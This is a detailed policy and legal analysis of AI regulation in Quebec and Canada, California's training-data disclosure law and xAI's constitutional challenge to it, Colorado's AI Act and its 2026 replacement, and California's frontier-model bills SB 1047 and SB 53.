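The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have gone well beyond privacy. The federal government introduced it in Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022, according to Gowling WLG. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and publish plain descriptions of the systems. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics objected that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing what it covered. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that listed types of high-impact systems and added duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. A House of Commons committee was still reviewing the bill when it died with the prorogation of Parliament in January 2025.

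Of the narrower bills that followed, Bill C-36 is the most similar to Quebec's law. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, introduced it in June 2026 as the third attempt in six years at federal privacy reform, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). It would set requirements for automated decisions in significant matters and require a risk assessment before information leaves the country, according to Canadian Government Executive's *Ottawa moves to modernize privacy rules for the AI era*. Both resemble Quebec's rules, though Ottawa may also have drawn on the EU's. Gowling WLG reports that the bill's maximum penalties would be higher than Quebec's: C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, and C$25 million or 5% for certain offences. A new federal commission for digital safety and data protection, rather than the existing privacy commissioner, would enforce the law.

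The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues in *Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act erodes federal privacy rights* that many of the bill's supposed benefits restate protections that federal law already provides. It also faults the bill for failing to address well-documented AI harms.

The bill had received no second-reading debate by July (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026), and in mid-September it was still waiting for the fall session (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). The law professor Michael Geist estimates that even if it passes, it would not take effect until about 2030 (Parliament Audit, *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026). Until then, section 12.1 will probably remain the most specific rule on automated decisions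 that private companies in Canada must follow.

### What Law 25 reaches in frontier models

Law 25 affects frontier models only where they involve personal information. If a company lets a frontier model decide without human involvement whether to insure someone, section 12.1 applies to that company. The model's developer has no duties under the section unless it makes fully automated decisions itself, for example by using software to close a user's account.

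The law affects AI developers most directly through their training data. Companies build the most advanced models partly by scraping (automatically copying) huge amounts of material from the web, much of it about identifiable people. The Commission d'accès à l'information considers scraping personal information incompatible with privacy law in several respects and has asked the legislature to define and regulate the practice. In 2023 it joined the federal commissioner and two other provincial regulators in investigating OpenAI's handling of personal information for ChatGPT.

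Law 25 does not require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights from theft, or delay a release. A developer must report a security incident only if it involves personal information and creates a risk of serious injury to the people concerned. If an AI agent broke into a power company's control system without accessing or altering personal information, Law 25 would not require a report.

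The Commission's 2026 review proposes a public debate on the future of privacy law. The debate would consider new controls on technology before it reaches the market, modeled on product safety law, and rules for every stage of design and production. These would still cover only technologies that involve personal information. A legislative committee must consider amendments within a year of receiving the review, but the Aylmer Bulletin's *Quebec's access and privacy watchdog seeks a sweeping overhaul* doubted that anything would happen quickly.

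## California's training-data law and the constitutional limits on states

Quebec's privacy regulator wants rules on scraping, but California only requires AI developers to describe their training data publicly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block it. xAI had no federal AI statute to cite, so it argued that the law violated the U.S. Constitution.

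### What developers must publish

California requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites before offering a generative AI system to Californians. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. Developers must name the datasets' sources or owners, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and give the types of data points and their number, which can be a range. They must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. Other topics include how they cleaned the data, when they collected and first used it, and whether they used synthetic (software-generated) data.

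The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law has no minimum company size and applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, for example by retraining it. A five-person firm that retrains an open model therefore has the same duty as Google. Systems used only for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defense systems available only to a federal entity.

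California's law applies wherever the developer is based. A company in Paris must publish a summary of its training data if Californians can use its chatbot, and people in Texas can then read it too. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, so the largest developers would have to publish something similar even if xAI won its challenge to California's law.

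AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

The first summaries are not very informative. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems by broad source, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. An illustrator could not learn from it whether OpenAI had trained a model on her drawings.

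### xAI's claims

xAI also posted a short disclosure as a precaution, but it feared that California would demand more. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) rests on three constitutional claims.

xAI first claims that the law takes private property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the amendment can protect trade secrets as property. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets that lose their value once rivals know them. In its motion, xAI gives legal data as an example. Many developers probably use the courts' own websites, so one that finds a less obvious source has an advantage until its competitors find out.

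xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It cites a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached charity. In xAI's view, California wants to expose "biased" data in order to influence what Grok says. The company adds that consumers learn more from tests of a model's performance than from a description of its training data.

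Finally, xAI claims that the law is too vague to follow. The law does not define "dataset", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages.

### Why the district court refused an injunction

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he accepted xAI could sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company. But to get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show it was likely to win.

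Bernal found the takings claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he criticized xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. To prove that it has secrets, a company in this position has to describe them, though courts can keep such evidence under seal. The vagueness claim failed because the 12 topics made "high-level summary" reasonably clear and xAI had used "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

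The First Amendment claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between competing products. Someone with medical questions might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He found nothing in the statute that tried to change what models produce. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, because evidence at trial might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that he did not hold the law constitutional.

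### The tests for compelled disclosure

How hard it is for a state to defend a disclosure law depends largely on which of three tests the court applies.

- **Strict scrutiny** generally applies when a law compels noncommercial speech with a particular content. The state must have a compelling interest and must tailor the law narrowly to it. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to most regulation of commercial speech and comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about advertising by an electric utility. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Bernal used this test.
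- **The *Zauderer* test** is the most lenient. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. A state may require factual, uncontroversial information about a company's product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome.

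California's supporters want courts to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the training summary to an ingredient label. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization, also wants a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Bernal was inclined to think AB 2013 would pass *Zauderer*, but he noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used the test outside cases about misleading advertising.

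Other scholars distrust mandatory transparency. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University has argued that when a state makes online publishers explain their editorial decisions, it gains a way to pressure them over those decisions. A developer could make the same argument about its choice of training data, though the analogy is weaker if the state asks only where the data came from. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted a similar concern when it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. But the following year it upheld an Oregon law that made drug companies report on their price increases.

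On November 9, 2026, the same court distinguished between kinds of required disclosure in a case about California's climate disclosure laws. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. Intermediate scrutiny applied because these were facts relevant to investors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court considered reports on emissions by suppliers and customers too remote from a company's own business to count as commercial speech, and found that this requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. A second law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk, also probably failed because it required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The decision was split and preliminary, and WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit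 Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) expected further review.

That reasoning probably helps California defend AB 2013, which mostly requires developers to disclose what they did with their own data. Some of the required disclosures are harder to defend because they may depend on facts that only other people have, such as whether billions of scraped pages include copyrighted material or who owns them.

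The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal nine days later. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, so a ruling for either side would leave the constitutional claims undecided. Bernal has paused his proceedings during the appeal, but developers must still publish their summaries.

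### What the pork case settled

xAI's motion did not use the dormant Commerce Clause, which protects interstate commerce from state laws. Others do want to use it against state AI laws, including the Trump administration, which has told its litigation task force to raise such claims.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all the pork they eat comes from farms in other states. The producers estimated that compliance would raise farmers' costs by about 9%, and most of those farmers could not vote in California.

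Courts strike down almost any state law that discriminates against businesses from other states. The pork producers conceded that California's pork law did not, because it applied equally to pigs raised in California and Iowa. AB 2013 also treats developers in San Francisco and Austin alike. A law that exempted Californian developers would probably be struck down.

The producers argued instead that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that in a national market many, perhaps most, state laws influence behavior in other states. A state AI law is therefore not invalid merely because it has effects beyond the state's borders.

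The producers lost their claim of undue burden 5 to 4. Under a test from 1970, a law that does not discriminate is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The five justices in the majority did not all agree on why the claim failed. Some thought that judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, and some thought that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Six of the nine justices still accepted the balancing test in some form, so an AI company with strong evidence of harm to the national market could still use it.

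An AI rule is less of a burden when a company can easily confine it to one state. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued in 2023 that online companies can now tell where their users are and treat them differently, which weakens many objections to state internet laws. A company can show a chatbot warning only to users in one state, but a rule about training is much harder to confine. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has argued that state rules on model development may fail the balancing test for this reason. The objection is weak against AB 2013, which only requires the developer to write a web page and does not restrict how it trains.

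### Publishing facts, changing outputs and stopping a release

Rules that require a developer to change what its model produces are the most vulnerable of the three kinds to constitutional challenge, because courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based restrictions if the output counts as speech. Otherwise, the state usually needs only a rational reason for the rule.

Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what models write because, although a program has no rights, its users have a right to receive information and its developers make choices about what it will say. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model generates text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He worried that the opposite view would subject many safety laws to strict scrutiny.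 Courts have not settled the question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, that the chatbot's output was speech.

People who publish AI-generated material themselves have a stronger claim. In October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked a California law on deceptive election content in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, makes altered videos of politicians.

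xAI has also challenged Colorado's AI Act and a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic intimate body parts to a picture of someone. The Minnesota law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. A judge refused a preliminary injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. Even a critic of both Musk and such apps, writing in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), thought the state had drafted its ban too broadly.

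Rules that require a developer to publish facts are the safest constitutionally, but the climate decision suggests a limit on what states can make frontier developers disclose. A developer's account of its catastrophic risks contains forecasts and judgments as well as facts, so it looks more like the financial risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked than like a list of datasets. California could argue that the developer is describing its own product and safety procedures. If that argument fails, states may be able to require a developer to disclose which tests it ran and the results, but not how dangerous it expects its next model to be.

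There is much less case law on whether a state can stop a model's release. Under *Ross*, the pork decision, a state has a good argument that it may forbid the sale of a dangerous model within its borders. An order not to release the model anywhere would be legally riskier, particularly against a developer with no connection to the state, because the opinion treated laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere as a separate question.

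A developer would also call such an order a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication, which courts view with great suspicion. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel accepted that argument for encryption source code, though the court later withdrew the opinion. Nobody can read a model's weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code. A ban based on what a model can do, such as breaking into a power company's network, would probably be easier to defend than one based on the text it might produce.

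## Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, was the first broad US state law on the use of AI in decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. The legislature later postponed the act's start, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued to block the act. On May 14, 2026, before the state had enforced any part of it, Polis signed a narrower replacement.

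### What the 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to education, a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or the price and terms of these. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could have changed the result. For example, a score that a recruiter read before rejecting an applicant would usually have qualified.

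The act required developers and deployers (the businesses that used their systems) to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" made the duty much broader, since it covered effects that nobody intended. For example, software that marks applicants down for gaps in employment applies the same formula to everyone, but it may reject more women, because more women take time off to raise children. An employer would have had to look for that effect.

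Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, is hard to plan for, so the act also listed specific steps. Courts would presume that a company that followed them had taken reasonable care. Developers had to give deployers documents on the system's training data, its limits and how they had tested it for discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment for each system at least once a year. The assessment was a written study of the system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. A company that discovered that its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data.

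Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### What Colorado took from the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by how risky their use is. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones and barely regulates most others. Colorado adopted the high-risk category. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring, some insurance pricing and public benefits, all of which Colorado also covered. Both laws divide duties between the company that makes a system and the company that uses it. Their definitions of AI are almost the same because both draw on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The European Parliament approved the EU act two months before Polis signed Colorado's, and the EU's member governments gave their final approval four days after he signed.

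Unlike the EU's AI Act, Colorado's act banned no uses of AI and did not require developers to prove that a system met the rules before selling it. The EU's act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in general, whereas Colorado's duties for high-risk systems covered only discrimination. Colorado's duty of reasonable care came from American law.

The act was probably the closest any US state came to adopting the EU's model, but other states did not follow. The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with legislators elsewhere who wanted similar laws. A bill in Connecticut failed the same month, after the governor threatened a veto, and Virginia's governor vetoed another in March 2025. Colorado has under 2% of the country's population, too small a share to produce a California effect on its own.

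### Polis's reservations and the delay

Polis signed the act but attached a statement asking its sponsors to revise it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. He feared that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and competition, and he wanted Congress to set national rules instead. He also objected that the act regulated results regardless of intent, while discrimination law generally targets intentional conduct.

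His objection about intent was only partly right. Since 1971, US employment law has let workers challenge neutral practices that have discriminatory effects. The act newly required companies to look for such effects without waiting for a worker to sue.

In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser publicly promised to revise the act. A bill to narrow it died in May 2025. On May 5, according to Rocky Mountain Voice, Weiser co-signed a letter with Polis, Denver's mayor and others asking the legislature to delay the act until January 2027, but that attempt also failed.

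Polis called a special session in August 2025, mainly to address a state budget shortfall, and put AI on the agenda. Negotiators nearly reached a deal but could not agree on how far developers should be liable for discrimination by their customers. The legislature instead passed a bill that only delayed the act's start date to June 30, 2026.

### The lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the new start date. It brought six claims, under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. The main one was about speech. xAI argued that the act made developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

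That claim was stronger against some parts of the act than others. A number that ranks a job applicant does not obviously express a view. But the act also left general chatbots such as xAI's Grok out of the high-risk category if their usage policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content and they played no substantial part in consequential decisions. The first condition concerns what a chatbot may write, and courts examine rules of that kind most strictly if the output counts as speech.

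The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In its equal-protection claim, xAI argued that this exception meant Colorado was forbidding some discrimination while approving other discrimination.

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. He had little choice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that Colorado's act itself caused discrimination. It said that outputs will "inevitably include disparities" between groups, so a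 company that fears liability will adjust its system until they disappear, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links the intervention to the December 2025 executive order that set up the federal task force against state AI laws.

The department was right that if a company measures only the gap between groups, the easiest way to close it may be to adjust scores by race or sex. But the act covered only unlawful disparities, and a company can often reduce a gap without considering race, for example by dropping a factor such as postcode that predicts little about job performance. The exception for diversity programs was probably easier to challenge, but no court ruled on any of these arguments.

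Instead the parties agreed to wait, and on April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause with two conditions. Weiser may not open an investigation or bring a case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

The order covers the 2024 act and any law replacing it that the legislature passed in the same session, so the parties evidently expected a replacement. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the pause as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, but read literally, the order protects every company in Colorado.

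### What the replacement requires

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The new act drops the earlier act's duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk-management programs, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes. It also drops the term "algorithmic discrimination".

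The replacement law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other information used in decisions about people. The term does not cover calculators, spell-checkers, ordinary spreadsheets or tools used only to summarize or organize information for human review. The law's list of consequential decisions is close to the original act's but omits legal services.

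The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers ADMT only if it is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options. Software can meet both conditions even if a person makes the final choice, so Colorado avoids the main weakness of Quebec's rule on "exclusively" automated decisions.

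Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, what its known limits are and how a human should review its output. They must also report significant updates. Deployers have duties at three points:

- Before using the system, they must give clear notice that they use it in such decisions. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
- Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a rejection or much worse terms, they must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. They must also explain how to ask for more, including the system's name, its developer and the sources of the personal data.
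- On request, they must explain how the person can get and correct the data, and offer "meaningful human review" as far as that is commercially reasonable.

The act defines human review in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. A clerk who confirms 300 refusals a day would not meet this standard. The phrase "commercially reasonable" weakens the requirement, though, because the act does not define it and a company with thousands of rejected applicants is likely to interpret it in its own favor.

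Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years to show that they complied. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible, but he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time. With that budget, the department cannot check many of the state's more than half a million small businesses.

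There are large exceptions. Hospitals and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except when they act as employers. Insurers that comply with an earlier Colorado law on their use of algorithms have to do little more. Lenders can use the notices that federal credit law already requires if the notices also include what Colorado requires.

A general chatbot is outside the definition if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The developer of a frontier model can therefore avoid most of the act by adding that prohibition to its terms of service. The condition no longer depends on what the chatbot writes, which makes it much easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge.

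The term ADMT comes from California, where privacy regulations on the same subject also start to apply on January 1, 2027. California's rules are narrower in that they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. Colorado has no minimum size and includes nonprofits. But California lets people opt out of the automated decision in some cases, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. Colorado does not give people that right. An employer operating in both states will need to study both sets of rules, although it could probably use much of the same paperwork for both.

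### A rejected job applicant under each act

A 56-year-old accountant in Denver applies for a job at a company with 400 employees. The company rents software that gives each of the 600 applicants a score out of 100, and the recruiter opens only the files that score above 70. Partly because the software misread a date on her résumé and recorded a three-year gap in her career, the accountant scores 58, so the recruiter never opens her file.

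Under the 2024 act, the company would have told her before the decision that it was using a high-risk system and what the system was for. When it rejected her, it would have given her the main reasons, including the supposed gap, and explained how much the software had contributed. She could have corrected the date and appealed, and a human would have reviewed the appeal if technically feasible.

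The company would also have had to study the software for discrimination every year. If older applicants were scoring lower for no good reason, the study should have shown it, and the company and its vendor would have had to address it. She would not have seen the study, which would have gone to the attorney general only if he asked.

Under the new act, she can learn from a link on the careers page that the company uses ADMT. Within 30 days of the rejection, she receives a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. The act does not expressly entitle her to the principal reasons for the decision. She can ask for her data, find the false gap and have it corrected, but she cannot demand that the score be corrected, because the act excludes scores and predictions. She can also ask for a human review, and if the company grants one, a person must read her résumé.

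So she may do nearly as well under the new act if her problem is a wrong date. She does much worse if the problem is her age, because the new act does not require anyone to check whether the software scores older people lower. She can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The new act helps her somewhat there, because it requires courts to divide the fault between the employer and the vendor and voids any contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination. But she would need evidence of a pattern across hundreds of applicants, and she knows only about herself. Careful employers will test their software anyway because they fear such lawsuits, but the 2024 act was meant for less careful ones.

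If her employer had only 30 staff, the comparison would be closer. The old act would probably have exempted the employer from the yearly study, but the new act's duties would still apply.

### The rulemaking

The act gives the attorney general until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on the explanations people receive and on their rights to correction and review. The signed text does not make the act's start date conditional on those rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way.

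Weiser's department took informal comments until July 13 and published draft rules on August 11. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from the Colorado Attorney General, offered two versions of the test for material influence. Under the first, an output would count unless its effect on the decision was trivial, even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output might not count if other information played a significantly larger part. Under both, the department would presume that the software had influenced a decision if the result matched its output and the decision-maker had either seen that output or received only the files the software had selected. The company could then offer evidence against that presumption.

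An interim draft of October 6 adopted the second version, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. That version favors business, because under it the act may not cover a recruiter who reads a whole résumé and then glances at a score. The act would still cover the Denver accountant, because the software kept the recruiter from seeing her file.

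The Chamber wants the presumption narrowed further. Crenshaw argues that it applies to a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, merely because the two agree. That is true at first, but the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer looked at substantial other information. Without any presumption, the state would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

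Other objections concern cost. The interim draft would make companies name the specific sources of a person's data, including data brokers and social media companies, which Crenshaw considers unworkable for firms with many vendors. The August draft also barred human reviewers from using ADMT in their review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. An employer therefore couldn't have a second model check the first and count that as human review.

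The department held its public hearing on October 26. Technology and banking groups complained about the tight timetable and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy organization, also testified, and it joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December 2026, so companies will have a few weeks at most to read them before having to comply. Businesses had asked for more time before the October draft, and Weiser's department replied in the draft's cover letter that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber then asked for at least a year from the publication of the final rules. Crenshaw points out that the department's statement does not bind future enforcement, which matters because Weiser's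 second and final term ends in January 2027, days after the act starts to apply.

### Whether the lawsuit is still alive

xAI's case is still open. The only entry on the docket between the April pause and mid-November was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. Some early reports, including one in HR Dive (2026), indicated that xAI would have to act within 28 days of either new rules or a new law. The order itself starts the 28 days from the adoption of final rules, which explains why xAI filed nothing after Polis signed the replacement in May. If Weiser adopts the rules just before his deadline, xAI will have until late January 2027.

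The original complaint is probably close to moot, since courts do not usually decide whether a repealed law was constitutional. However, the replacement does not repeal the old act until January 1, 2027, so the 2024 duties seem to have been nominally in force since June 30, 2026. Weiser's rulemaking notice still cites a section of the old act as one source of his authority. This hardly matters in practice, because only he can enforce those duties and the court's order forbids him to.

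xAI may amend its complaint to attack the new act, but it would have less to attack. The exception for diversity is gone, along with the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so most of the equal-protection claim has lost its object. That claim was also the Justice Department's ground for joining the case. xAI could still argue that the developer documents are compelled speech, as it has argued against California's training-data law. It would first have to show that the new act applies to it, which is doubtful if it does not sell Grok for hiring or lending.

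The pause on enforcement may matter more than the claims. As written, the order bars Weiser and his successor from pursuing violations of the new act until two weeks after a ruling on a request that xAI has not yet made. If xAI never makes the request, the state will presumably have to ask the court to lift the pause. The new act could therefore take effect on January 1 with nobody able to enforce it.

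### Why Colorado retreated

Colorado had a draft replacement for its 2024 act before xAI or the Justice Department went to court, so their lawsuits alone cannot explain the repeal. Polis had set up the Colorado AI Policy Work Group to find a compromise. The group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a draft bill from March, proposed to repeal the act and regulate automated decision-making technology, with a definition that the legislature adopted almost word for word. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the language that Polis released also made developers liable when customers used a tool as designed and it discriminated. The final act divides liability along similar lines, which settled the question over which the deal had collapsed in August 2025.

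Opposition inside Colorado began even earlier. Polis had doubts about the act on the day he signed it, and a month later he, Weiser and the sponsor promised changes. The legislature postponed the act in August 2025, more than three months before the executive order that singled out Colorado. The replacement starts in January 2027, the date Polis and Weiser asked for in May 2025. Business opposition and a sympathetic governor are enough to explain most of the retreat.

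Federal pressure probably had some effect on the final stage. The working group wrote its draft after the executive order, so its members knew that a broad act would bring a federal lawsuit and might cost Colorado grants. The lawsuit must also have weakened supporters of the 2024 act, because after April 27 the alternative to a compromise was an act that Weiser had agreed not to enforce. That may help explain the lopsided votes. But the June 30 start date and the end of the legislative session in mid-May would each have forced a decision anyway.

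Two months after Colorado repealed its AI Act, a new federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

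## California's SB 53 on frontier developers

Unlike Colorado's act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) targets the developers of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a much stronger bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they published, but it lets them decide how safe a model must be before release.

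### The bill Newsom vetoed

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, describes SB 1047's requirements. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have written guidance and updated the list of covered models.

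If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million.

The shutdown requirement covered only models that companies directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This weakens the objection from critics, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, that the requirement was technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it cannot switch off copies that other people run, but the requirement did not cover those copies.

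Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of how people used it. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. He was open to a state acting alone, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

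These reasons do not fit well with the law he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and gives no more consideration to where a model is used. The main change was how much the state required of companies above the threshold.

### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so the state can let them design their own safety practices if it makes them disclose enough for others to check.

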